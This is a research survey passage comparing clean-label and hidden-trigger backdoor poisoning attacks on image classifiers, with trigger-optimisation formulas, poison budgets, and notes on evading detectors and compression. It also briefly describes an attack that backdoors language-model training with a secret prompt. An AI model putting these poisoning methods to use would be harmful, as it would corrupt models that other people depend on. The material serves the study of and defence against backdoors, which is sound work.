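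A clean-label attacker can't always make up for a weak trigger by adding poison, because the target class has a limited number of images. Wu and colleagues put triggers on 250 goldfish in Tiny-ImageNet, half of the target class. BadNets succeeded 17% of the time and Blend 28%. Even with the most effective way of choosing the goldfish, the rates were 39% and 44%, and only 250 goldfish were left to poison. An attacker who can contribute new goldfish photographs could poison more, but the class would then become noticeably larger than the rest.

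Poisoning much of a class can also reveal the attack to anyone who checks the accuracy of each class. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, when 70% of the target class carried a trigger, accuracy on ordinary images of that class fell from 94% to around 85%, while accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%.

In Huang and colleagues' attacks, every class is a target, so an attacker who keeps the labels correct can poison images from all classes instead of just one. Their simplest trigger uses a different patch for each class. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 95% success with 500 poisoned images when the labels were changed (their text gives 84% for what appears to be the same experiment). With correct labels, it achieved only 24%, even with 25,000 poisoned images, half of the training set. Matching the success of changed labels would therefore take more than 50 times as many poisoned images, and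 the size of the target class does not explain the difference.

### When a clean-label attack comes out ahead

Chen and colleagues found that their clean-label attack did better than both dirty-label attacks they tried, on all three networks and all three datasets. The attack used a global poisoning rate of 0.1% and a trigger optimised on a surrogate model. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 7% for dirty-label BadNets. They suggest that the dirty-label attacks had too few poisoned images for the model to learn the connection between trigger and label. Zeng and colleagues' optimised trigger also beat dirty-label BadNets with the same 25 images.

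These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the trigger changed as well. Chen and colleagues' attack had an easier task, since it only had to make one source class look like one target class, such as cats like birds. They also strengthened the trigger at test time, for instance to three times its training strength. A dirty-label attacker could optimise and strengthen a trigger in the same way.

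Huang and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they computed the triggers for both kinds of attack with the same method. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeded 22% of the time with 1,000 mislabelled images and 24% with 10,000 correctly labelled ones. Even with an optimised trigger, the attack needed roughly ten times as many poisoned images when the labels were correct.

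## Can better-designed triggers replace label control?

An arbitrary trigger such as the yellow square in *BadNets* works because the model can hardly fit the false labels without learning it. If the attacker must keep the labels correct, the model can fit them without the trigger, but the attacker may still be free to choose the pattern. If some patterns are easy enough to learn with correct labels, control over labels might hardly matter.

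The Narcissus attack, by Zeng and colleagues, uses a trigger that resembles the target class. The Checkerboard attack, by Yang and colleagues, uses a pattern that photographs almost never contain. Both papers report success rates above 95% on CIFAR-10 with no more than 25 poisoned images, all correctly labelled. But when Yang and colleagues tested Narcissus, it succeeded 0.53% of the time.

### A trigger that resembles the target class

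To attack the class "bird", a Narcissus attacker looks for a single faint pattern δ that makes a surrogate model more confident that pictures of birds show birds:

δ* = arg min Σ L(f(x + δ), t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255

The sum runs over the attacker's own pictures x of the target class t, f is the surrogate model and L is the loss. The limit lets the pattern change each colour value by at most about 6% of its full range. Zeng and colleagues think of the resulting pattern as the most representative feature of the class, so adding it to a picture of a truck should also move the model's prediction towards "bird".

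They made sure that Tiny-ImageNet shared no classes with the victim's data, trained the surrogate on it, and then trained the surrogate for five more passes on CIFAR-10's bird images. Starting from a blank pattern, they calculated how each of its values affected the loss on a batch of bird images, adjusted the pattern to lower the loss, and cut back any value that exceeded the limit. After a thousand rounds, they added the pattern to 25 randomly chosen bird images. To activate the backdoor in the trained model, they made the pattern three times as strong.

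The attack succeeded 97.36% of the time, compared with 88% for dirty-label BadNets with the same number of images. Three photographs of the singer Miley Cyrus were enough for a 99.89% success rate on PubFig, and 50 images of bullfrogs were enough for 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. The surrogate didn't have to match the victim's network. Across nine combinations of the two, success rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82% to 100%.

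Turner and colleagues' attack perturbs birds to make them harder to recognise, whereas Narcissus makes them easier to recognise. The Narcissus pattern consists of features that networks use to recognise birds, so a new network presumably gives it some weight while learning from the thousands of birds that don't carry it. In the earlier worked example, the trigger's weight started at zero, so an attack like Narcissus would have worked poorly, because a picture that the model already recognises does little to increase that weight.

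### A trigger that photographs rarely contain

Yang and colleagues design the trigger without a surrogate. They treat it as a shift that moves every picture in the same direction, and look for the shift that stands out most from the ways pictures already differ. Brightening a whole picture stands out very little, because photographs vary a lot in brightness.

They measure this separability with the Fisher discriminant ratio. It compares the distance between the averages of two groups, here pictures with and without the trigger, with the spread inside each group. For a pattern δ of strength α, the ratio comes to

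(α²/2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, a table of how much each pixel value varies and how closely it varies with each of the others. Its inverse gives the most weight to changes that are rare in natural images.

An attacker without any data doesn't know Σ. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced its inverse with an assumption, namely that a pixel usually resembles the pixels directly above, below and beside it. They also required the pattern to be the same in red, green and blue, so that it changes only brightness. If gᵢ is the change to pixel i, on a scale from −1 to +1, the attacker wants to maximise

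λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum covers all pairs of neighbouring pixels, the second covers all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A pair contributes the most when one pixel is at +1 and the other at −1. A checkerboard gives every pair these opposite values, since each square borders only squares of the other colour. In a block of two by two pixels, which has four neighbouring pairs, uniform brightening contributes 0 to the first sum, vertical stripes contribute 8 and a checkerboard contributes 16. The second sum is the same for all three. Yang and colleagues proved that the checkerboard and its inverse are the only two best patterns, whatever the values of λ and β.

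To see whether a network would actually learn the pattern that their formula favours, they put eight different patterns on 20 CIFAR-10 airplanes, each with a strength of 10/255:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard with squares of 2 × 2 pixels | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.01% |
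| Checkerboard with squares of one pixel | 95.72% |
| Computed from all 50,000 training images, any colours | 10.23% |
| Computed from all 50,000 training images, brightness only | 93.48% |

The checkerboard had the highest success rate, but separability doesn't explain all the results. The pattern computed with any colours should in principle have been at least as separable as the others, since it uses the real variation in CIFAR-10 and has the fewest restrictions, yet it succeeded only 10% of the time. Horizontal and vertical stripes get the same score from the formula on a square image, but their success rates differ by 26 percentage points. Much of the attack's strength seems to come from changing only brightness, which Yang and colleagues justify with general facts about natural images rather than the formula.

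The checkerboard pattern needs very little poison on CIFAR-10, where poisoning a single airplane image gave a success rate of 74.41%. A network trained on clean data classified only 5.20% of the checkerboard images as airplanes, so the pattern alone doesn't explain the attack's success.

The 100-class ImageNet subset was harder to attack. The attack succeeded 83.76% of the time when it used 520 images, 40% of the target class, at a strength of 16/255. With 460 images the rate was 59.23%, so using slightly fewer images made the attack much less successful.

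The attack was also weaker against transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches. Yang and colleagues trained two of them from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned airplanes, and the attack succeeded 50.23% and 35.77% of the time. With 100 poisoned airplanes, the rates rose to 76.06% and 53.58%. Both networks were also worse at the ordinary task, which fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 offers. A pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned on the ImageNet subset learned the backdoor about as well as the conventional networks did, with a success rate of 79.21%.

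### Why Narcissus scored 0.53%

Yang and colleagues gave every attack in their CIFAR-10 comparison 20 images and, where applicable, a limit of 10/255. Zeng and colleagues had used 25 images and 16/255 in the original Narcissus paper. The test-time trigger differed more, since Zeng and colleagues had strengthened it to 48/255. Yang and colleagues first left it at 10/255 and then raised it to 15/255, which brought Narcissus to 0.97%.

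Two other groups have tested Narcissus on CIFAR-10. Narcissus was the optimised trigger that Nguyen and colleagues combined with their selection of hard images. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, compared it with their own attack, once with all triggers held to the same strength and once with each attack's original settings.

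| Test of Narcissus | Poisoned images | Limit in training | Strength in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 16/255 | 48/255 | 97.36% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, random images | 25 | as published | as published | 56.16% |
| Yu and colleagues, original settings | 500 | as published | as published | 92% |
| Yu and colleagues, equal strength | 500 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 50% |
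| Yang and colleagues, amplified | 20 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 0.97% |
| Yang and colleagues, not amplified | 20 | 10/255 | 10/255 | 0.53% |

Amplification clearly matters. Without it, Narcissus's success rate in Yu and colleagues' test fell by 42 percentage points to 50%, even with 500 images. That 50% is slightly inflated because the test included images that already belonged to the target class. Excluding them would leave about 44%.

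Yang and colleagues describe their appendix as using each attack's published settings, but it probably doesn't show Narcissus with its amplified trigger. It therefore probably doesn't answer the objection that they handicapped their rivals. Narcissus reaches 50.1% in the appendix with 500 poisoned images, but it reached 92% in Yu and colleagues' test with original settings. The scores of five of the nine rival attacks in the appendix match, to the nearest percentage point, those that Yu and colleagues measured at equal strength. Four of those five did better in Yu and colleagues' test with original settings.

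However, the weaker trigger can't easily explain a result as low as 0.53%. Zeng and colleagues also tried a limit of 2/255 with 25 images and still reported about 31%. Even if they tripled that trigger in use, it was fainter than the one in Yang and colleagues' test. A difference of five images is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Zeng and colleagues attacked the class "bird" and trained for 200 passes through the data, while Yang and colleagues attacked "airplane" and trained for 100. Nguyen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also appear to have attacked "airplane", so the choice of class may partly explain the gap.

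The 97% therefore looks favourable to Narcissus and the 0.53% unfavourable. Nguyen and colleagues' 56% is probably a better guide to what 25 random images can do. Under Yang and colleagues' conditions, the checkerboard succeeded 95.72% of the time without any amplification, an advantage too large to dismiss. But their comparison doesn't show that Narcissus fails when used as intended.

### What the attacker needs instead

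Attackers who give up control of the labels have to bring something else. The requirements differ a lot between attacks:

| Attack | Data | Model and computation | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets with false labels | A few images from other classes | None | Almost anything, including a physical sticker |
| Narcissus | Target-class images and related public images | A surrogate model | A computed pattern, tripled in use |
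| Yu and colleagues' attack | Half of the training set in the experiments | Two networks, about seven hours of training for CIFAR-10 | A separate pattern for each image, also in use |
| Checkerboard | Target-class images, up to 40% of the class | None | A fixed pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel |

Computation is the least serious of these obstacles. Yang and colleagues found that attacks relying on surrogates or heavy optimisation, including Narcissus, generally took between 17 minutes and 28 hours on one graphics card. The checkerboard, which anyone able to edit an image file can make, took less than a tenth of a second.

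A stronger trigger can also work in place of a better-designed one. When Yu and colleagues added the same random noise to 500 CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 12% at a strength of 16/255, barely above the 10% that a model without a backdoor scores by their measure. The rate was 99% at 32/255. However, a stronger trigger makes the changes to the training images more visible. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, BAAT, an attack that uses a generative model to edit visible attributes of the pictures, reached 93.40% and beat the unamplified checkerboard.

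Both Narcissus and the checkerboard depend on fine detail, which a victim can destroy without knowing about the attack. When Yang and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 85, the checkerboard's success rate fell below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Resizing would presumably do similar damage. A coarser checkerboard with 2 × 2 pixel squares resisted compression better, but Yang and colleagues also used more poison: 100 images on CIFAR-10 and 650 on ImageNet, where that was half of the target class. It then succeeded 48% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet, and amplification raised these rates to 98% and 86%.

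Narcissus has a similar weakness. A detector that looks for fine-grained patterns caught every image with the original trigger. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the trigger to smooth patterns, which lowered the detection rate to 59%, and used 400 poisoned images instead of 25. This attack succeeded 90.30% of the time, almost exactly as often as an older smooth trigger did with 400 false labels.

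These triggers also limit where an attack can be used. An attacker can put a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, but adding a pattern that covers the whole image requires access to the file that the model receives. Zeng and colleagues designed a small square version of Narcissus for physical objects, optimising it over random positions, rotations and changes of colour, and they report that it works. They couldn't amplify it, because an attacker can't exactly control the pixel values that a camera records.

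### Has the gap closed?

On CIFAR-10, better-designed triggers have very nearly replaced label control, at least for an attacker who can edit image files. A clean-label attack with the checkerboard trigger reached 74% success with one image. A dirty-label attack also needs at least one, so the ratio n_clean/n_dirty can't exceed 1 at that success rate. To reach 95.72%, the clean-label attacker needed at most 20 images, so the ratio there is at most 20. The 140-fold difference between dirty-label and clean-label BadNets on the same dataset therefore came mostly from using an arbitrary trigger.

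The same argument reveals almost nothing about the ImageNet subset. A dirty-label attack with the checkerboard might need nearly as many images as the clean-label one or only a handful, and Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include false labels. Either way, an attacker who controlled labels would not be limited by the size of the class.

An attacker who uploads photographs to a website that compresses them, or who wants to trigger the backdoor with an ordinary object, can't rely on a pattern of alternating pixels. False labels are still valuable to this attacker because they work with a crude trigger. Someone who can submit exact files both for training and at test time has much less use for false labels.

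### Correct labels in learning theory

These experiments leave open whether a better learning algorithm could make correctly labelled poison harmless. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues studied this mathematically in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021). Their attacker can add any set of correctly labelled examples to make the model misclassify a particular test input. Their "attackable rate" is the share of test inputs for which such an attack exists.

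Adding a correctly labeled example to the training data can cause a classifier to make errors. Suppose a classifier separates negative from positive numbers by drawing its boundary halfway between the closest negative and positive examples. With examples at −0.2 and 0.2, the boundary is at 0. If an attacker adds the number 0.02 with the correct label "positive", the boundary moves to −0.09, and the model misclassifies −0.05 as positive. Support vector machines place their boundaries this way. Blum and colleagues show that these classifiers can have a large attackable rate even when they are optimal by the usual standard of accuracy.

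Blum and colleagues also considered an attacker who can add at most t examples. They found that, for classes of models with a bounded VC dimension, the training data needed for robust learning grows almost in proportion to t. VC dimension measures how many different ways the models can label a set of points.

The result shows that correct labels alone don't make a training set safe, but we can learn much less from it about backdoors in neural networks. The attackable rate counts only ordinary test inputs, which excludes a picture of a truck with a checkerboard over it. A network could therefore have an attackable rate close to zero and still misclassify every truck that carries the trigger. Blum and colleagues also describe how much data the best possible learner would need, whereas the networks in these experiments use standard training and have far too many parameters for such a guarantee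 to be useful at realistic sample sizes.

Yu and colleagues derived bounds specifically for clean-label backdoors in neural networks. If α is the target-class poisoning rate, the error on ordinary inputs is, with high probability, at most

(4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × the error on the poisoned training set

plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. With a tenth of the class poisoned, the factor is about 4.2. It grows without limit as α approaches 1, which matches what Turner and colleagues saw when they poisoned a whole class. But one of the extra terms is proportional to the network's width times its depth. For a network 512 units wide and 18 layers deep, trained on CIFAR-10, that term comes to more than 100 before an unspecified constant, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound explains the direction of the effect and offers no usable guarantee for networks of this kind.

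A second bound gives three conditions under which the backdoor itself will work. The trigger should lower a clean network's confidence that a target-class image belongs to its class, it should be similar from image to image, and it should be an easy shortcut for telling poisoned images from clean ones. Yu and colleagues tested this with 500 CIFAR-10 images. A trigger that only lowered the clean network's confidence succeeded 22% of the time, and one that only provided a shortcut succeeded 30% of the time. Their attack, which combines the two in different parts of the image, reached 93%.

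Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, use the first of these conditions to explain why existing faint triggers work less well on AI-generated training images. On a ten-class ImageNet subset with the trigger added, a clean network's average confidence in the correct class was 0.45 for generated images and 0.33 for natural ones. On a dataset of pets, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29, a difference too small to explain much. Narcissus deliberately breaks the same condition, since its trigger makes the surrogate more confident of the correct class, so the conditions are evidently not necessary for a backdoor, though they are sufficient.

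## What happens when the trigger is absent from the training data?

If an attacker puts the same coloured square on a hundred photographs of birds and leaves the labels alone, an annotator who checks the labels would find nothing wrong. But someone scrolling through the photographs might notice the repeated square. They could then search the whole dataset for it, delete every picture that has it, and block the square when the model is in use. A fainter square is harder to see, but the poisoned pictures still share a pattern.

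In a hidden-trigger attack, each poisoned picture has its own faint noise instead of the trigger square. Training on these pictures has to make the model react to the square, even though the square never appears in the training data. The two main ways to design the noise are feature collision and gradient matching.

### Feature collision

A neural network's earlier layers turn a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses the features to choose a class. Two pictures that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. For example, they altered a correctly labelled picture of a dog until its features almost matched those of a particular fish. After training on the altered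 dog, the last layer also classified the fish as a dog. A single poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 trials. However, the last layer had more adjustable weights than training pictures, so it was certain to fit the poison.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash turned this method into a backdoor. They take a picture t from the target class and a picture from the source class, paste the trigger on the second one to get s̃, and search for a poisoned picture z:

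z = arg min ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖₂², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

Here f(z) stands for the features of z. The constraint keeps every colour value within ε of the original, and Saha and colleagues usually set ε to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. To a person, z looks like the target-class picture t, so its label is correct, but the last layer receives features close to those of a source-class picture with the trigger.

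If the victim trains only the last layer, the attacker gets nearly the same effect as from a false label. That layer receives only the features, so training it on z is almost the same as training it on s̃ labeled as the target class.

A picture made this way might work only for one source picture with the trigger in one place. Saha and colleagues therefore produced many poisoned pictures together. At each step, they pasted the trigger at random positions on a new random set of source pictures. They paired each poisoned picture with a source picture that had similar features, then moved the poisoned picture's features slightly closer to its partner's.

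The attack was tested on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as coffeepots (the source class) and Scottish deerhounds (the target class). The trigger was a coloured patch covering less than 2% of the picture. The training data included 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones from the target class. Only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network already trained on ImageNet, was trained to tell the two classes apart. Without poison, this classifier recognised 98.7% of the source images with the trigger. With poison it recognised 43.7%, so the attack succeeded about 56% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

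Saha and colleagues also ran BadNets with false labels and a visible trigger in the same setting. These are the success rates, calculated from the accuracies they report:

| Poisoned images | Hidden trigger, correct labels | BadNets, false labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 78.6% | 77.7% |

An attacker who uses correct labels and hides the trigger is therefore at almost no disadvantage here. This is what one would expect if the two kinds of poison are nearly indistinguishable at the last layer.

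The attack was weaker when any class could be the source. In a test with 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, it succeeded 69% of the time for a single source class and 31% of the time for all the others together. Saha and colleagues suggest that a small set of poisoned images can't represent the features of so many different images with the trigger.

### Why feature collision needs a known, fixed network

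If the victim also trains the earlier layers, the features change and the poisoned picture can stop resembling the triggered one. Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they retrained a whole network. The early layers changed until the poisoned picture's features again resembled those of its own class, while the last layer hardly changed. They then used about 50 poisoned pictures and blended a faint copy of the chosen picture into each, which raised the success rate to at most 60%.

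Saha and colleagues also found that their attack got weaker when the victim retrained more of the network. When they matched the features of an earlier layer, the attack succeeded 50% of the time if the victim retrained only the last layer and 35% if the victim retrained the last three.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) retested the attack on CIFAR-10. It succeeded 69% of the time in a setting close to the original, but 18% of the time when the victim used ResNet-18, a more common network. The success rate was also below 20% when the attacker prepared the poison on a different network from the victim's.

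When the victim trained a network from scratch, the success rate was 2.67%. But Schwarzschild and colleagues had also halved the limit on pixel changes to 8/255 and used a smaller patch, so training from scratch may not explain the whole drop. A later test in *Sleeper Agent* restored the 16/255 limit and poisoned 1% of the training set, but the success rate still averaged only 4% across three networks trained from scratch.

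### Gradient matching

Souri, Fowl and colleagues designed Sleeper Agent for networks trained from scratch. Their method imitates the effect of a mislabelled picture on training, so it doesn't depend on the features of one fixed network.

Each training step changes the model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. An attacker with label control could add triggered trucks labelled "bird", and their gradient would push the model towards the backdoor. An attacker without label control can't add those pictures, but can still calculate their gradient on a surrogate model. Call this gradient g_adv. The attacker then adds noise to correctly labelled birds until their average gradient, g_train, points in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is

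1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The whole expression is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The gradients depend on the model's current parameters, so noise designed on a cleanly trained surrogate may stop working as the victim's model learns from the poison. Souri and colleagues therefore paused four times while designing the noise to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data. They also chose to poison the target-class images with the largest gradients, which tend to be hard for the surrogate to classify.

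Both steps helped a lot. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, gradient matching alone succeeded 34% of the time. Retraining the surrogate raised this to 59%, choosing the images raised it to 63%, and the two together gave 85%. The attack also worked with fewer images, though less often:

| Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 24.71% |
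| 100 | 2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 10% | 85.27% |

These rates cover only triggered images from one source class, averaged over random pairs of classes. With 500 images, most trials exceeded 95%, so a few must have had much lower rates to bring the average down to 85%. Souri and colleagues note that large objects in some classes may dominate the picture even with the trigger on it. The trigger covered a sixteenth of each test image, which isn't small.

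Gradient matching can also work with images from outside the target class. When Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 images drawn from all ten classes and kept every label correct, the attack succeeded 42% of the time. With 1,500 images, it succeeded 67% of the time. An attacker can therefore get around the limit that class size places on other clean-label attacks, though this makes the attack less efficient. On ImageNet, they poisoned about 500 images from the target class alone, and the attack succeeded 44% of the time. Those images made up more than a third of the class, since no ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training images.

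### What a Sleeper Agent attacker has to know

The 85% figure applies when the surrogate has the same design as the victim's network. When Souri and colleagues prepared the poison on one ResNet-18 and the victim used a different network, the success rate fell to about 30%. Using several surrogates of other designs raised the average to 54%. The attack therefore works against an unknown network, but much less reliably.

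The attacker also has to know the training data. Souri and colleagues trained their surrogates on the victim's training set before poisoning it. Zeng and colleagues object that someone who contributes photographs to a shared dataset often can't see what others contributed, or even which classes the dataset will contain.

A careful inspector may also notice the noise at 16/255, but when Souri and colleagues halved that limit, success with 500 images fell from 85% to 37%. Software may detect poisoned images that people miss. Spectral Signatures, a filter that looks for examples whose features stand out within their class, lowered Sleeper Agent's success rate to 37% and reduced the model's accuracy by about two percentage points. The same filter did poorly against feature collision, finding none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of Saha and colleagues' ten class pairs.

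### Does hiding the trigger cost extra?

The checkerboard attack by Yang and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time with 20 images, while Sleeper Agent needed 500 to reach 85%. This 25-fold difference can't be attributed to hiding the trigger alone, because the attacks differ in several other ways.

| Attack | Trigger in the training images | Which inputs it affects | Victim's training | What the attacker needs |
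|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' perturbation attack | Visible or faint patch | All classes | From scratch | A surrogate trained on several classes |
| Narcissus | Faint pattern | All classes | From scratch | Target-class images and related public images |
| Checkerboard | Faint pattern | All classes | Mostly from scratch | Target-class images |
| Feature collision | None | Mainly one source class | Last layer of a pretrained network | The same pretrained network |
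| Sleeper Agent | None | One source class | From scratch | The training data, and ideally the network's design |

Sleeper Agent has an easier task than the checkerboard because it has to make the model misclassify only one source class. But its attacker can use almost any patch as the trigger, even one that would work as a sticker, which the checkerboard doesn't allow.

Zeng and colleagues' comparison has similar problems. With 25 CIFAR-10 images, they measured success rates of 4.87% for feature collision, 6.00% for Sleeper Agent and 97% for Narcissus. They call the comparison unfair to Narcissus, whose attacker knows less about the training data. But it was also unfair to the other two attacks, because Saha and colleagues had designed feature collision for pretrained networks, and 25 images is half the smallest number that Souri and colleagues tried with Sleeper Agent.

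In Souri and colleagues' comparison, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80% of the time and Turner and colleagues' attack 4%. The comparison was unfair to the older attack because Souri and colleagues faded its trigger, which is normally much easier to see, to keep all changes within 16/255. The result shows that the older attack fails under Sleeper Agent's constraints, but it provides little evidence about how much a visible trigger helps.

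*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison, using real objects as triggers. The model recognised ten people, and the attacker wanted it to mistake one person for another when the first wore sunglasses. In the visible version, the attacker added correctly labelled photographs of the second person wearing sunglasses. In the hidden version, the attacker used gradient matching to add noise to photographs of the second person without sunglasses. Both versions poisoned 10% of the second person's photographs, or roughly 33 pictures. For four of the five pairs of people tested, the visible version never succeeded, while the hidden version succeeded at least 97% of the time.

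Hiding the trigger doesn't have to weaken a clean-label attack, because gradient matching imitates the effect of a false label. But the hidden version required more knowledge, since its attacker knew the design of the victim's network. In the fifth pair, the visible version reached 82%, probably because the target person already wore similar glasses in some photographs.

The trigger wasn't entirely absent from the poisoned photographs, either. When Dao and colleagues amplified the noise in the photographs, it seemed to show the shape of the sunglasses, so the model may have learned something about them from traces too faint for a person to recognise.

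### Do newer attacks need less?

Dao and colleagues' attack doesn't require editing files when the model is in use, but it doesn't clearly require less poison. With 5% of the target person's photographs poisoned, success ranged from 85% to 99%, but the victim started from a network already trained on faces. In a second experiment, the attacker wanted the model to mistake cats with a tennis ball for other animals. Even with 10% of the target class poisoned, success ranged from only 10% to 36%. Dao and colleagues suggest the attack was less successful here because a tennis ball hides much less of a cat than sunglasses hide of a face.

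Real objects also add a risk of discovery, because other people wear sunglasses too. In one test, the poisoned model mistook 13.9% of the photographs of other people in sunglasses for the target person. Dao and colleagues reduced this to 2.5% by designing the noise so that the model still classified those people correctly. Limiting an attack to one source class can therefore help the attacker, even though it makes the backdoor less powerful.

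*Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to language model training. The aim is to make a model respond to a secret prompt with a secret answer, although the poisoned text doesn't simply contain the two together. The attacker still needs a pretrained language model as a surrogate to calculate the gradients.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reduces the knowledge required. The attacker has neither the victim's data nor a surrogate model with the same design as the victim's. The attacker puts one trigger in the training images and then uses related triggers that the model has never seen. On inputs from every CIFAR-10 class except the target, these new triggers succeeded 93% of the time with 250 poisoned images and 97% with 500. But each poisoned image still contains the original trigger, and the main experiments use false labels. An inspector could therefore find the poison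 through either the trigger or the labels, even if blocking that trigger would not stop the related ones.

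## Can changing labels alone plant a backdoor?

An annotation contractor receives finished photographs and returns only labels. A dishonest one could not use any of the attacks described so far, because each adds a sticker, a faint pattern or noise to the photographs.

An attacker can get around this by using a trigger that some of the photographs already contain, such as a particular background colour, and relabelling those photographs. Alternatively, the attacker can choose any trigger and find label changes that make ordinary photographs affect training much as triggered ones would. Some papers call both kinds clean-image attacks.

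### Triggers that the photographs already contain

In *Clean-image Backdoor* (2023), Kangjie Chen, Xiaoxuan Lou and colleagues attacked multi-label models, which list all the kinds of object in a picture instead of choosing one class. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker finds the training pictures that contain all three and falsifies their labels, for instance by deleting "car" from the list. When the combination appears later, the model may overlook an object, report one that isn't there or mistake one for another.

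This attack works poorly on models that give each picture a single label, because there are no combinations of labels to use. Jha and colleagues point out that it then amounts to relabelling random members of the source class. When they relabelled 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images from one class, the attack success rate was only 16%. Relabelling all 5,000 images in the class raised the rate to 95%, but clean accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points because the model had learned the wrong label for the class, with or without the trigger.

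In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a trigger that works when each image has only one label. They gave random weights to the nine pixels in the bottom-right corner of a CIFAR-10 image and used a high weighted sum of their colour values as the trigger. They then assigned the target label to the 5% of training images with the highest sums, about 2,500 images, some of which already had that label.

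The attacker has to relabel every image above the chosen threshold, because the model would learn to ignore the feature from any that kept their correct labels. The feature also has to be simple, so that the model learns it before some other pattern in the relabelled images.

About one picture in twenty already has a total high enough to activate this backdoor, and the attacker can raise the total of other pictures by slightly changing their corner pixels. With a standard image network, the attack succeeded on 90% of the pictures that naturally had a high enough total and 48% of the edited ones. With a small transformer, the rates were 63% and 39%. Rong and colleagues warn that complicated data augmentation could disrupt the attack. Even ordinary cropping and flipping might do so, since these made Turner and colleagues' single-corner trigger useless.

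A natural trigger also causes errors when nobody is attacking. Suppose 5% of ordinary pictures have the trigger feature, nine tenths of those belong to classes other than the attacker's target, and the model misclassifies 90% of that group. Clean accuracy then falls by about four percentage points. The attacker can reduce this loss by choosing a rarer feature, but the model then has fewer relabelled examples to learn from.

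### Searching for a better natural trigger

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, looked for features that a model can learn from very few examples. They trained a generator G that takes a picture x, its class y and a switch c, which is either 0 or 1, and produces an altered picture x̂. The generator has to learn what the switch should change, which might be the colour of the background.

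Two other networks guide the generator. A discriminator D tries to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. A recogniser Q tries to work out the position of the switch from the picture, which pushes the generator to make the two versions easy to tell apart. The training objective is

min over G and Q, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λ·E[log Q(c | x̂, y)]

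where E is an average over pictures and λ sets the importance of the recogniser. All three networks also receive the picture's class, and the switch is independent of it. This encourages the generator to use differences within a class, such as light and dark backgrounds behind birds, instead of features that distinguish birds from trucks.

The attacker then runs the recogniser on the real training pictures outside the target class and relabels those that look most like the "switch on" version. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker passes a new picture through the generator with the switch on. Xu and colleagues show that the attack success rate is at least

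1 − δ − ε

where δ is the model's error rate on real pictures like the relabelled ones, and ε measures how much the generated pictures differ from those. If δ is 5% and ε is 10%, the attack succeeds at least 85% of the time.

They count the budget as a share of the images outside the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is a share of 45,000:

| Share relabelled | Changed labels on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | Changed labels on CIFAR-100 | Attack success rate |
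|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 98.5% | about 50 | 45.9% |
| 0.5% | 225 | 100% | about 250 | 92.1% |
| 1% | 450 | 100% | 495 | 96.7% |

At the 0.1% budget, clean accuracy fell by 0.2% on average, and by no more than 0.5% for any class. The attack reached nearly 100% success after four passes through the data, compared with eleven for BadNets. An attacker who could see only a tenth of CIFAR-10 still succeeded 90.3% of the time.

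The attack needed both the discriminator and the recogniser. Without the discriminator, it succeeded only 9% of the time at the 1% budget, probably because the generator learned to fool the recogniser with changes that had no effect on the victim's model. When Xu and colleagues removed the recogniser and relabelled the darkest 1% of the images instead, the success rate was 43%.

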